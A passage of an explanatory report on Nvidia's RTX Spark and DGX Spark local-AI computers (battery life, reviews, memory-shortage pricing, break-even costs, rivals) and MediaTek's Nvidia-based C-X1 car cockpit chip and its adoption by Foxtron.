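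The two results are consistent. Airline rules keep most laptop batteries below 100 watt-hours. A battery of that size lasts eight hours at an average draw of 12.5 W, which is plausible for documents and web pages, and 100 minutes at 60 W. The 60 W includes the screen, so the chip in Hunt's laptop was probably running well below its 80 W maximum.

The modest power limit also helps explain why RTX Spark stays fast without a charger. Many gaming laptops have a separate GPU that needs more power than the battery can supply, so they slow down sharply when unplugged. A battery can supply most of what RTX Spark needs, at least for an hour or so. MediaTek's power management also contributes, but reviewers didn't separate its effect from Microsoft's and TSMC's contributions.

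Running AI locally will drain the battery much faster than office work, because a busy agent can keep the GPU working for long periods. An owner who wants to run an agent all day will need to keep the laptop plugged in.

### Verdicts against the MacBook Pro

*RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers* (Endicott, 2026) collected early reviews that praised the laptops as true competitors for AI and creative work. Sag thought the CPU and immature software held the laptops back. In November, *Surface Laptop Ultra review* (Hardawar, 2026) called the machine the most powerful Surface yet but placed it behind Apple.

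Tom's Guide published differing opinions on how RTX Spark laptops compare with the MacBook Pro. *I've been living with Nvidia's RTX Spark for a week* calls the chip "not a MacBook Pro killer", while *I broke up with my MacBook Pro for Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* describes the reviewer's switch to the Surface.

Barr and Sag reached different conclusions mostly because they had different priorities. Barr agreed with Sag that the M5 Max is faster, and he found the Surface thicker than Apple's laptops and nearly a pound heavier than some 14-inch models. He still thought the Surface might be his favorite laptop of the year because it combined portability with high performance on battery power. Sag gave more weight to the CPU and to programs that don't yet run well on Arm, but he considered RTX Spark a strong portable machine for local AI.

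In *'It's a beast, but not at everything'*, Udinmwen (2026) surveyed the reviews and concluded that the Surface met expectations, but that buyers needed to be big fans of local AI. This seems right for the 128 GB version, whose main advantage is room for large models. The case for other buyers depends more on Windows itself. In *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is good for Windows*, Hardawar (2026) argued that the chip could improve Windows PCs in general, even for people with no interest in local AI. If more developers release Arm versions of their programs, owners of Arm-based Qualcomm laptops will benefit too.

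## Prices, supply and demand for local AI computers

Local AI computers became much more expensive in 2026. The 128 GB DGX Spark cost $3,999 when Nvidia began selling it in October 2025 and $6,995 a year later, largely because of a worldwide memory shortage. RTX Spark laptops start at $2,599, but the cheapest have too little memory for the large models that Nvidia advertises. The machines suit people who need privacy or work offline, but they cost less than cloud AI only under heavy use.

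### What the machines cost

| Date | DGX Spark version | Price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 128 GB | $3,999 |
| February 2026 | 128 GB | $4,699 |
| October 2026 | 128 GB | $6,995 |
| October 2026 | 64 GB | $4,999 |

In its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026), Nvidia attributed the first increase to "memory supply constraints" and said the hardware had not changed. The notice covered only Nvidia's own Founders Edition, and the company warned that other shops might take longer to adjust. Some took months; buyers could still find a DGX Spark for close to $3,999 in September, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026).

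By then, other manufacturers' versions cost about $1,000 more than Nvidia's list price, although the ASUS version had been the cheap option at launch. These versions also tend to have less storage, starting at 1 terabyte compared with Nvidia's 4, according to heise's *AI Workstation Nvidia DGX Spark*.

The 64 GB version of the DGX Spark went on sale on October 23, only through partners such as Dell. Nvidia said it would give developers more possibilities for local AI. Gavois (2026), in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*, found this an odd description of a machine with less memory, since memory is what large models need most. The 64 GB version costs $1,000 more than the 128 GB version did a year earlier.

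The 64 GB version is a poor choice for anyone who may later need more memory, because its memory can't be upgraded. Funk notes that it keeps the fast network connection, so owners can link several to run bigger models. But two 64 GB machines cost $9,998, which is $3,003 more than one 128 GB machine. The pair should be faster, since it has two GPUs and twice the total bandwidth, but the single machine is better value for a buyer who only needs enough memory for a model like gpt-oss-120b.

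Preorders for RTX Spark laptops opened on October 7. *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) lists models from the $2,599 Surface Laptop Ultra to the $3,799 Dell XPS 16, and *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) gives the same lowest price. *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated news summary, gives a starting price of $2,399 but attributes it to Nvidia's blog. The summary appeared 11 days later, so a cheaper model or a discount may explain the difference.

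Neither end of Hunt's range should be taken as the price of a 128 GB laptop. The base Surface has only 24 GB. The two current versions of DGX Spark differ by $1,996 in price and 64 GB in memory, or about $31 per gigabyte. At that rate, another 104 GB would add about $3,200 to the price of the base Surface, for a rough total of $5,800. This estimate could easily be far off, because laptop makers negotiate their own memory prices and part of the $1,996 may pay for storage. The Register, which Gavois cites, describes the smaller DGX Spark as having half the storage as well as half the memory.

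The entry price was lower than some analysts had expected. In June, the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted that laptops with the N1X chip would start at $2,899 and those with the smaller N1 at $1,799. Chiappetta still listed the "price premium" among the platform's drawbacks.

### Why the memory shortage matters so much here

AI data centers need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the GPU. The main memory manufacturers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, earn more from HBM than from ordinary memory. Gavois explains that they have therefore shifted production toward HBM, making ordinary memory scarce and expensive. The Spark machines use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also found in phones, but it still competes with HBM for the same manufacturers' capacity.

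Higher memory prices make every computer more expensive to build, especially those with a lot of memory. If the price rose by $10 per gigabyte, a laptop with 16 GB would cost $160 more to build and one with 128 GB would cost $1,280 more. The manufacturer of the 16 GB laptop could absorb the increase or cut back on other parts. Reducing the memory in the 128 GB laptop would take away its main selling point.

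Storage has also become more expensive, which adds to the cost of Nvidia's version with its 4-terabyte drive. The price has risen by $2,996 since launch. Even if memory accounted for the entire increase, that would be about $23 per gigabyte of memory.

Gavois calls Nvidia both the engine and the "victim" of the crisis, because its data-center GPUs create much of the demand for HBM. Nvidia is a victim only in a limited sense, since it gains far more from the data-center boom than it loses on small desktops. MediaTek is in a weaker position because it still depends on phones, and expensive memory reduces demand for those too.

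### Shipments and revenue

The best-known sales estimate for RTX Spark is from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, who expected Nvidia to ship 10 million chips in two years, according to Sohail (2026), in *MacBook Neo Racked Up More Than 10% Of RTX Spark’s Two-Year Shipment*. Kuo made the estimate before the laptops had prices. The estimate is also for chips shipped, which can exceed laptops sold if manufacturers build up stock.

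Ten million in two years averages 1.25 million a quarter. That is about 74% more than Qualcomm's partners managed with Snapdragon X laptops in their first full quarter, and would be around 1.4% of a PC market the size of that quarter's.

Kuo's estimate is a small share of all PCs but a large number of expensive ones. Sohail compared it with figures for Apple that the research firm IDC published in early June. Apple had shipped about 1.1 million units of the $599 MacBook Neo but only 550,000 of the M5 MacBook Pro. If those figures cover roughly a quarter, Kuo's quarterly average is more than twice the MacBook Pro's shipments. Sohail thought reaching the estimate could prove a "Herculean task", and the memory shortage supports his view. Nvidia would probably need the cheaper N1, or much lower memory prices, to reach it.

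Early sales are hard to judge from Nvidia's reported revenue. Its Edge Computing category combines the Spark machines with other products for PCs and cars, and RTX Spark laptops had been in shops for only ten days when the latest reported quarter ended. Nvidia would have sold chips to the manufacturers earlier, so the quarter probably includes some RTX Spark revenue, but the amount can't be determined from the category total. MediaTek's 2025 computing revenue doesn't help either, because it predates RTX Spark.

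Success would matter much more to MediaTek than to Nvidia. At Kuo's figure of 5 million chips a year, every $100 a company earns per chip is worth $500 million a year. That would equal half of MediaTek's computing revenue in 2025, but only about 0.1% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the current rate.

### The case for local AI and IDC's objection

In *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026), published two days after the June launch, IDC says the case for these machines is "mostly about money". Cloud services charge for the tokens an agent uses, so an agent that works all day in the background can become very expensive. IDC also mentions privacy, security and faster responses. Local models work offline too, which is useful on a plane or at a remote research station.

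Earlier attempts to sell local AI give some reason to doubt demand for it. Microsoft built its Copilot+ category around the NPU, but according to IDC it launched with fewer features than promised, and few developers wrote software for the processor. RTX Spark relies on the GPU instead, which should attract more developers, but ordinary buyers may still not want to run models at home. TechNews' *RTX Spark 超級晶片攻 AI PC，能否改寫市場引關注* (2026) reports one analyst view that RTX Spark is a bet on unproven demand. Other analysts it cites think Nvidia could change the market if AI agents become more common.

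IDC's main objection is that the best models are not available for local use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep theirs in the cloud, and their businesses depend on this. Local machines therefore have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and IDC expects these to remain weaker. The three companies still have the strongest public models in December 2026, so this part of the objection holds.

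The gap is wider on a single machine because the best open models are so large. In 2025, a commenter on the hardware site TechPowerUp pointed out that even the smallest compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model at the time, is 133.56 GB. That is about 1.6 bits for each of its 671 billion parameters, and it still does not fit in 128 GB of memory.

IDC's proposed solution is a combined subscription, in which the user's own GPU handles simple jobs and the cloud handles difficult ones. In June, none of the companies behind the leading models offered one. They have a reason to hesitate, since they would have to put a capable model on customers' machines and give up some of the usage they charge for.

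The lack of such a subscription is less of an obstacle than IDC suggests. Users can already build a similar arrangement with OpenShell, Nvidia's program for controlling agents. They would have to pay for the cloud service separately and accept a weaker local model, but many routine jobs, such as sorting files or summarizing email, don't need the best model. Companies may care more about control. IDC found that IT departments would not let agents run on managed computers without strict limits, and it considered OpenShell unproven.

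### When a machine pays for itself

A machine has paid for itself when the cloud fees it has avoided equal its price plus the electricity it has used:

break-even tokens = machine price ÷ (cloud price per token − electricity cost per token)

The example below uses the 128 GB DGX Spark at $6,995. It runs gpt-oss-120b for one user at 50 tokens a second, near the top of the measured range. The computer draws 160 W, and electricity costs an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens take about five and a half hours and use $0.13 of electricity. The three cloud prices are also assumptions, chosen to show the range.

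| Assumed cloud price per million tokens | Tokens to break even | Running day and night | Running 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.1 billion | 5.1 years | 22 years |
| $3 | 2.4 billion | 1.5 years | 6.8 years |
| $10 | 0.7 billion | 5.4 months | 2 years |

Because the memory shortage has raised prices, a machine running day and night (first row) now takes 5.1 years to break even. At the launch price of $3,999, it would have taken 2.9 years.

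The attractive result in the last row is a fair comparison only if the two models are similar. Cloud services tend to charge much less for an open model like gpt-oss-120b than the leading companies charge for their best models. Someone who replaces a $10 model with gpt-oss-120b saves money partly by accepting worse answers.

The table leaves out the cost of reading prompts, and including it favors the local machine. Suppose an agent reads ten tokens for each one it writes, and the cloud service charges $1 per million tokens written and $0.20 per million read. DGX Spark reads prompts at more than 1,100 tokens a second, so reading lengthens its working time by less than half but triples the cloud bill. The machine then breaks even after about two and a quarter years of continuous use. Running several agents at once would shorten that time further.

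A designer who would have bought a $2,000 laptop anyway should count only the extra cost of an RTX Spark model as the cost of local AI computing.

IDC's cost argument is therefore strongest for developers and companies that run agents most of the day. A person who asks a few dozen questions a day will never save enough in fees to cover the price of the machine. The savings hardly matter to a law firm that cannot send client files to an outside company.

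### Apple, AMD and Qualcomm

AMD and Apple also sell machines with large amounts of shared memory. The prices in the table come from different dates, and rising memory costs have probably affected the older ones.

| Machine | Maximum memory | Bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $6,995 in October 2026 |
| RTX Spark laptops | 128 GB | Up to 300 GB/s | From $2,599 with less memory |
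| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktops | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | About $3,000 when DGX Spark cost $4,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | About $4,700 when DGX Spark cost $4,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | Over 800 GB/s | Roughly $4,000 for the entry model in 2025 |

AMD's bandwidth figure comes from the same TechPowerUp commenter. It is plausible because the chip's 256-bit memory connection would deliver exactly that bandwidth at 8 billion transfers a second. AMD's machines also run x86 programs, so they suit a buyer who wants one fairly cheap computer for both local models and everyday work.

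Apple is the strongest rival for very large models. *DGX Spark vs. Mac Studio*, a comparison from DGX Spark's launch, lists the M3 Ultra Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory and more than 800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 GB at four bits per parameter, so it fits on the 512 GB Mac Studio but would need three linked DGX Sparks. The same comparison favors Nvidia for CUDA, FP4 support and connecting machines.

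Qualcomm competes with RTX Spark mainly as the other supplier of Arm chips for Windows. Windows buyers have been slow to move to Arm. In 2024, Arm and Qualcomm suggested that Arm could reach half of the Windows market within five years. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm ABI expected Arm to have no more than 13% of the whole PC market in 2025. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, claimed a share of more than 10%, counting only Windows laptops above $800 in US shops in one quarter.

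RTX Spark has entered that narrow segment. Judging by Qualcomm's figure, people who spend more on a laptop seem more willing to try Arm, which is encouraging for Nvidia and MediaTek. But RTX Spark laptops cost more than three times that $800 threshold, and far fewer people buy computers at such prices.

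## Dimensity Auto: MediaTek cockpit chips with Nvidia graphics

The C-X1, the top model in MediaTek's Dimensity Auto family, combines an Arm CPU with an Nvidia GPU to run a car's screens, voice assistant and games. It came out of an agreement the two companies made in 2023. The AI computing power MediaTek claims for it is far more than a typical in-car language model needs, but the company has published little about the chip's memory, which limits how fast such a model can answer. The main competitor, Qualcomm, supplies more than 70% of the chips for central cockpit computers in China.

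### What a cockpit chip does

In older cars, the instrument panel, radio and navigation system each have their own small computer, often from different suppliers. Carmakers are replacing these with a cockpit domain controller, one computer for the whole cabin. According to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek Enters Automotive Digital Cockpit Riding on Holistic Solution, Strategic Partnerships* (2024), the controller typically also handles voice control, the head-up display, and the systems that monitor the driver and passengers. The cockpit chip is the controller's main processor.

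With a single chip, a map can move from the center screen to the driver's display, and the voice assistant can control what every screen shows. The carmaker also has fewer systems to update. But one overloaded or faulty chip can affect the whole cabin.

More than half of new cars in China have a cockpit domain controller, according to Gasgoo's *Chinese Smart Cockpits Going Global, The Real Battle Has Just Begun*. Chinese buyers complain online about slow touchscreens, and some people compare the animations in slow motion. Carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to pay for fast graphics.

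Language models add to the demands on the chip. Older voice assistants recognize a limited set of commands, such as "set temperature to 20 degrees", while a language model can also work out what to do when a passenger says the sun is in her eyes. A model that runs in the car keeps working without a signal, as in a tunnel, but cloud models can look up current information, so carmakers also want a good mobile connection. Counterpoint Research's *Beyond Perception* forecasts that 2026 and 2027 will be the turning point for AI agents in Chinese cockpits.

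### From the chiplet plan to the C-X1

Under the 2023 agreement, as Nvidia described it, MediaTek would develop car SoCs and add an Nvidia GPU chiplet, connected by a fast, coherent link. GB10 later used the same arrangement. The plan also covered Nvidia's CUDA and TensorRT software, its DRIVE OS operating system for cars, and DRIVE IX, which monitors the driver and cabin. Huang promised benefits for all types of car, "from luxury to entry-level", but Nvidia named no chips and gave no launch date.

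Ten months later, at Nvidia's GTC conference on March 18, MediaTek (2024) named the first chips: the C-X1 for premium cars, the C-V1 for entry-level cars, and the C-Y1 and C-M1 in between. The announced lineup covered the full range that had been promised. All four chips would have an Nvidia RTX GPU, run language models in the car and support DRIVE OS.

Since then, MediaTek has concentrated on the most expensive model. At the Shanghai auto show on April 23, MediaTek (2025) presented the C-X1 as "ready for OEM integration", meaning carmakers could start designing it into cars. MediaTek did not mention the other three models at the launch. They still appear on its product page, *Dimensity Auto Cockpit Platforms*, so MediaTek has not openly dropped them. However, a 2026 company blog post lists the C-X1 alongside two differently named premium chips, the MT2718 and MT2716, which MediaTek says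 can already run several operating systems at once.

MediaTek (2026) renamed the chip Dimensity AX C-X1 in May 2026, before the Computex fair. The announcement described no hardware changes. In August, the joint release with Nvidia still used the older family name, Dimensity Auto.

Also in August, MediaTek approved a memory chip from the German manufacturer Infineon for the C-X1. The memory chip stores the firmware and startup code, and AutoTechInsight's *MediaTek qualifies Infineon 512-Mb Quad SPI NOR Flash* describes it as an option for "future smart cockpit systems". Carmakers need approved parts like this before they can build a complete computer, so the work had moved beyond the C-X1 itself. Foxtron had already agreed to use the C-X1.

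#### What happened to the chiplet

MediaTek's C-X1 announcements from 2024 to 2026 say that the chip "integrates" an Nvidia GPU but do not mention a chiplet. "Integrates" could mean a separate die in the same package or an Nvidia design on MediaTek's own die.

Tom's Hardware's *MediaTek rolls out first processors with built-in Nvidia graphics* took the 2024 announcement to mean that MediaTek had licensed Nvidia's GPU design and software. That would be unusual, because Nvidia had been offering to license its graphics technology since 2013 but had never announced a customer.

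The licensing explanation is more likely. MediaTek said in 2024 that it had made all four chips "highly integrated" to reduce the cost of parts, and a second die with its own link and more complex packaging would add to that cost, a particular problem in an entry-level car. But the wording is not proof, since people also call GB10 an SoC although it has two dies. Examining the silicon would settle the question.

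The choice between a chiplet and a shared die matters more to Nvidia and MediaTek than to carmakers, who get Nvidia graphics and can run CUDA programs either way. Nvidia could improve a GPU chiplet while MediaTek kept the rest of the chip, but with a shared die the companies have to redesign and manufacture the whole chip for each new GPU.

### Inside the C-X1

#### Processor and graphics

The C-X1 uses a 3-nanometer production process, the same size as TSMC's most advanced process when MediaTek launched the chip. Its CPU has several cores that use version 9.2-A of Arm's instruction set. Arm's large and small cores can share a version, so the number doesn't indicate their speed. MediaTek's announcements don't include the number of cores or their clock speed.

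The GPU belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, like those in GB10 and RTX Spark. The chip supports ray tracing and DLSS. MediaTek (2026) claimed at the Beijing auto show in April that the GPU can draw 4K graphics at 60 frames per second, but did not name a game or say whether this relies on DLSS. MediaTek's *Dimensity Auto Cockpit Platform C-X1* suggests that passengers bring their own game controllers.

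#### AI performance

MediaTek claims "up to 400 TOPS" (trillion operations per second) of AI performance. The C-X1 can run AI work on its GPU and on a deep learning accelerator, a more specialized processor for neural networks. MediaTek does not specify the number format behind the 400 TOPS or how much each processor contributes.

How the C-X1 compares with GB10 depends heavily on the missing number format. If MediaTek counted FP4 operations with sparsity, as Nvidia did for GB10's petaflop, the C-X1 would have 40% of GB10's peak performance, and its peak without sparsity would be about 200 TOPS. If MediaTek counted eight-bit operations without sparsity, the C-X1 would be far more powerful.

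#### Memory

Memory is the largest gap in the published specifications, because MediaTek's announcements give neither its capacity nor its bandwidth. SemiDrive, a Chinese rival, has estimated what a car needs. According to Huanqiu's *芯驰科技发布X10,AI座舱将迎来怎样翻天覆地的变化?*, the company wants a 7-billion-parameter model to begin answering a 512-token prompt within one second and then generate 20 tokens a second, which it says takes a chip with 30–40 TOPS and 90 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

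The arithmetic supports these figures:

2 operations × 7 billion parameters × 512 tokens ≈ 7.2 trillion operations

3.5 GB per token at four bits × 20 tokens per second = 70 GB/s

SemiDrive's safety margins are reasonable, because chips rarely reach their peak speed and a model that also interprets images needs more computation. By this standard, the C-X1 has about ten times the arithmetic speed it needs, so a buyer should ask about bandwidth first. SemiDrive's X10 chip has 154 GB/s, which limits the same model to at most 44 tokens a second.

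MediaTek also claims that its "decoding optimization" cuts the bandwidth a large model needs by 90%, which would reduce the 70 GB/s in the example to 7 GB/s. Speculative decoding made some models on DGX Spark at most twice as fast, so a tenfold saving would be remarkable. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token could achieve it, but the saving would then come mostly from the model's design. MediaTek gives no test that would allow a comparison.

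#### Screens and connections

The Nvidia-based cockpit chips can drive several displays, including a single screen that stretches from one windshield pillar to the other, and show different videos on them. MediaTek gives no maximum number of displays for the C-X1.

MediaTek advertises the C-X1 with 5G, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but these require additional chips. The 5G modem is a separate chip, the MT2739, which also connects to satellites where there is no mobile network. MediaTek says the modem's built-in AI reduces stuttering by 30% when the car switches connections, such as when entering a tunnel. MediaTek's *Dimensity AX* also lists Wi-Fi 7 and Bluetooth under connectivity products, not cockpit chips. In April 2026, the company demonstrated Wi-Fi 8 for cars and planned to introduce it later.

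Keeping the modem separate lets a carmaker change it to suit each country's mobile networks and rules without replacing the computer that runs the screens.

### How the chip handles a spoken request

Suppose a driver asks, "Why is that yellow light on, and can you cool down the back?" while a child in the back seat plays a game. The details would depend on the carmaker's software, but the request could pass through the C-X1 like this:

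1. Microphones pick up the question. Audio processors on the chip filter out road noise and the sound of the game.
2. A speech model converts the question to text, unless the main model can take sound directly.
3. A program that MediaTek calls the Orchestrator applies the carmaker's rules for choosing between the car and the cloud. This question concerns the car itself, so it goes to the local model.
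4. The software adds the state of the warning lights, the matching passage of the owner's manual and a list of functions the model may use. The model reads all this, perhaps 512 tokens, in about a second by SemiDrive's standard.
5. The model outputs a request to lower the rear temperature. Another program checks whether the request is allowed and passes it to the air conditioning.
6. The model generates an explanation of the warning light, and a speech program reads it aloud.

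A 40-token explanation takes two seconds to generate at 20 tokens a second. People talk much more slowly than that, so the car can start speaking once the model has generated the first few words. Faster generation would mainly help with complicated requests, where the model has to use several functions before it can answer.

While the model runs, the GPU also has to keep drawing the speedometer, the map and the game. At 60 frames per second, it has 16.7 milliseconds to draw each set of images, but the model needs 50 milliseconds per token. If the model occupied the whole GPU for one token, each screen would miss about three frames and the map would visibly stutter.

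The C-X1 offers two ways to avoid this. A carmaker can run the language model on the deep learning accelerator, as the product page recommends, and leave the GPU to the screens. Several AI models can also share the GPU through Multi-Process Service, Nvidia software that lets programs use different parts of a GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. MediaTek claims this increases the models' total output by up to 50%. This would help when the speech, language and camera models are all active.

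With either method, the processors still compete for memory bandwidth if they share memory, as they do in most SoCs. Sending finished 4K images to one screen at 60 frames per second takes only about 2 GB/s, although drawing a game takes much more. The 7-billion-parameter model takes 70 GB/s, so the voice assistant could slow down the graphics even when it runs on a different processor.

### Which functions the chip must keep apart

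A frozen game is annoying, but a missing brake warning can be dangerous. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, has four levels of requirements, from ASIL-A to the strictest, ASIL-D. MediaTek states that its Nvidia-based cockpit chips meet ASIL-B for four functions:

- warning lights on the instrument display
- warning sounds
- detection of a frozen camera image
- driver monitoring

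The third item deals with a frozen reversing camera picture, which drivers may easily overlook because it still looks normal. A child who walks behind the car after the picture freezes will not appear in it.

The chip separates these functions from entertainment with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system and area of memory. The carmaker can run the instruments under QNX, a system designed to respond within fixed times, and games under Android. If a game crashes Android, the hypervisor can restart it while QNX keeps showing the speed and warning lights.

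Driver monitoring is harder to separate because it also relies on AI. It has to detect that the driver is falling asleep even if the voice assistant is busy and a passenger is editing a video. The system therefore has to reserve computing time for it, and probably memory bandwidth too, something GB10 cannot do directly. MediaTek lists "hardware virtualization" and "data isolation" for its car chips, but these mainly keep programs from accessing each other's data and do not by themselves guarantee that each program gets its data on time.

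A hypervisor also cannot help if the whole chip fails. For an entry-level Dimensity Auto chip, MediaTek's partner Infineon supplies a separate microcontroller as a "safety companion", according to AutoTechInsight's *Infineon and MediaTek collaborate to develop cost-efficient digital cockpit*. The microcontroller keeps the instruments safe if the main chip has an error. Qualcomm includes a similar controller, a "safety island", in its latest cockpit chip.

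### Qualcomm's chips and its lead in the market

Qualcomm's nearest equivalent to the C-X1 is the Snapdragon Cockpit Elite. The table uses the companies' own claims, including those in Qualcomm's *QAM8397P*.

| | MediaTek C-X1 | Qualcomm Snapdragon Cockpit Elite |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Arm v9.2-A cores | Qualcomm's own Oryon cores; target of 3 times the previous generation's speed |
| GPU | Nvidia Blackwell with ray tracing and DLSS | Qualcomm Adreno; target of 3 times the previous generation's speed |
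| AI | Up to 400 TOPS | Target of 12 times the previous generation's NPU performance |
| Displays | Several; graphics up to 4K at 60 frames per second | Up to 16 |
| Cameras | Front, cabin and bird's-eye view | Up to 20 |
| Safety | ASIL-B for four listed functions | Designed for ASIL-B systems |

These claims do not show which chip is faster. Qualcomm mostly compares its chip with an older one. TechInsights' *2025 Lynk & Co 900 Cockpit Controller with dual Qualcomm SA8295P SoCs* (2025) lists the SA8295P, an earlier Qualcomm cockpit chip, at up to 60 TOPS. Twelve times that would be 720 TOPS, well above MediaTek's 400. But Qualcomm does not name its baseline chip, and the two companies may count operations differently.

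Qualcomm also has an advantage with carmakers that want fewer computers. A sister chip, Snapdragon Ride Elite, handles both the cockpit and automated driving, according to Qualcomm's *QAM8797P*. MediaTek instead pairs the C-X1 with Nvidia's DRIVE AGX for driving. A combined chip can save money and space, while separate chips make it easier to upgrade one function and to keep a fault in the cabin from affecting the driving system.

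The combined design is already in production. In January, Qualcomm (2026) announced that the D19, a car from the Chinese maker Leapmotor, was entering mass production with two of these chips. They run the cockpit, driver assistance, lights, doors and climate control. Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion, Qualcomm Unveils Another Major Move* cites a Qualcomm figure of up to 2,000 TOPS for the platform. This isn't directly comparable with the C-X1's 400 TOPS, because much of the Qualcomm platform's performance is for driving.

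MediaTek's best selling point is Nvidia's software. Many developers train their AI models on Nvidia GPUs, and they can move CUDA programs to the C-X1 with fewer changes than a Qualcomm NPU would require. MediaTek says carmakers can therefore offer new models "before anyone else", but that goes too far, because companies are already developing AI features for Qualcomm's chips without CUDA. At a Qualcomm event in 2026, the Chinese software company Banma showed an assistant that ran a 4-billion-parameter model on the chip in the D19. CUDA may save development time, but a carmaker switching from Qualcomm would have to adapt and retest the rest of its cockpit software.

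Qualcomm is far ahead in China. The table shows cockpit domain controller chips in new passenger cars. The 2026 data come from Bohao, in *Rankings of smart cockpit component suppliers in China (Jan.-May 2026)*, and the 2025 data come from Gasgoo's *Rankings of smart cockpit component suppliers in China (Jan.-Dec. 2025)*.

| | Qualcomm | MediaTek |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in 2025 | 7,186,739 | 128,457 |
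| Share in 2025 | 72.7% | About 1.3% |
| Chips installed, January–May 2026 | 2,706,662 | 165,333 |
| Share, January–May 2026 | 71.8% | 4.4% |

MediaTek installed more chips in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its monthly average tripled. Qualcomm still installed 16 times as many. Bohao attributes Qualcomm's lead to mature chips, long experience in adapting them to cars and close relationships with carmakers. These relationships also benefit Qualcomm's newest generation of chips. Mercedes-Benz and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto had already chosen it when Qualcomm presented it in 2024, according to ABI Research's *Unveiling Snapdragon Elite, and Multiyear Strategic Collaboration with Google*.

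Nvidia graphics probably contributed little to MediaTek's growth. Counterpoint Research's *China Digital Cockpit Application Processor Market Heats Up* credits the growth to MediaTek's work with BYD, the electric-car maker. The two companies developed the D9000, a cockpit chip used in several of BYD's flagship models, according to GII Research's *Automotive Intelligent Cockpit SoC Research Report*. At the Beijing show in April, MediaTek pointed to three other Chinese cars that use its S1 Ultra and P1 Ultra chips (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Two cost only 100,000 to 150,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000 to $21,000. The third, from Chery, can run a local language model with up to 1.3 billion parameters and drive ten displays.

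MediaTek also said at the show that it had shipped more than 35 million Dimensity Auto units to over 20 carmakers. This total must include many products other than cockpit chips, since the family also covers modems, Wi-Fi and small components. MediaTek therefore has many customers in the car industry, but most of them have not bought its most expensive processor.

Counterpoint predicted in 2024 that MediaTek would sell its own technology in mainstream cars and use Nvidia's to enter the premium segment. The first half has held up well so far. On the second, Blanchard (2026) calls MediaTek a relatively late entrant in *Does FOXTRON's Adoption of Dimensity AX C-X1 Validate MediaTek's Automotive Ambitions?* but thinks Nvidia's name will help it reach carmakers it would have struggled to win alone.

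The C-X1 may soon face competition from a newer MediaTek chip. In April 2026, MediaTek said it would launch a 2-nanometer cockpit chip "in the near future", but did not say whether the chip would have an Nvidia GPU.

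## Foxtron, DRIVE AGX and the way into production cars

Foxtron, Foxconn's electric-car subsidiary, is the only confirmed adopter of the C-X1, and no car on sale is confirmed to use the chip. MediaTek and Foxtron announced their agreement on June 1, 2026 without naming a model, a date or a quantity. At the car industry's usual pace, the first cars would arrive between late 2028 and 2031.

### What Foxtron agreed to

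MediaTek (2026) calls the agreement a "global and multi-year partnership". The C-X1 is to go into "premium automotive solutions across the partners' ecosystems", which could mean finished cars, cockpit computers or a platform that other brands adapt. A single expensive model would satisfy that wording. Evertiq's *FOXTRON, MediaTek to advance intelligent vehicle experiences* (2026), a trade report from July 7, adds no terms.

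The agreement is between MediaTek and Foxtron, though Nvidia supplies technology for the C-X1. Foxtron's chairman, Andy Lee, said the deal combines his company's electric-car platform with MediaTek's cockpit platform. Mike Chang, who runs MediaTek's car business, said it "signifies our growth in the automotive sector". Rishi Dhall, Nvidia's vice president for cars, said he looked forward to safe and enjoyable cockpits. None of the three mentioned DRIVE AGX, Nvidia's driving computer.

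Foxtron's business model makes the outcome harder to predict. The company, founded in 2020, designs and manufactures cars under contract, starting from its own reference vehicles. This could help MediaTek, because much of the work of adapting the C-X1 to one Foxtron platform would carry over to every brand that uses it. But a brand still has to order a car, and it may want a different cockpit.

Blanchard, whose firm works for many technology companies, thinks the agreement moves MediaTek from developing a platform to putting it in vehicles, which it had seemed to struggle to do. He also lists the timing and scale of Foxtron's cars among the things to watch. The agreement shows that a manufacturer wants the chip, but Foxtron has not yet announced a car that uses it, so the chip may not reach drivers.

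### Other carmakers

In July 2025, *MediaTek's C-X1 takes market by storm to fuel 2026 revenue*, by DIGITIMES reporters Liu and Kuo, described the chip as gaining traction. The headline now looks premature. MediaTek may have earned some revenue from chips for test vehicles, but Foxtron is still the only publicly named customer. MediaTek also has no confirmed car using the C-Y1, C-M1 or C-V1, the cheaper chips with Nvidia graphics that it announced in 2024.

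MediaTek's other cockpit chips have done better. ResearchInChina's *Automotive Intelligent Cockpit SoC Research Report, 2026* (2026) lists the S1 Ultra and P1 Ultra in the Deepal L06 and Nevo Q05, two cars from the Chinese maker Changan. It also reports that XPeng planned to replace a Qualcomm chip with MediaTek's MT8676 in its MONA M03 in April 2026. None of these chip names belongs to the Nvidia line. XPeng's plan is still encouraging for the C-X1 because it suggests that a carmaker is willing to move an existing model from Qualcomm to MediaTek.

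### How the C-X1 works with DRIVE AGX

A driving computer such as DRIVE AGX uses data from cameras and other sensors to locate nearby vehicles and people. It then predicts how they will move, plans a path, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. It repeats this cycle many times a second. MediaTek says the C-X1 can work with DRIVE AGX Thor, the successor to Nvidia's Orin. Thor and the C-X1 both have Blackwell GPUs.

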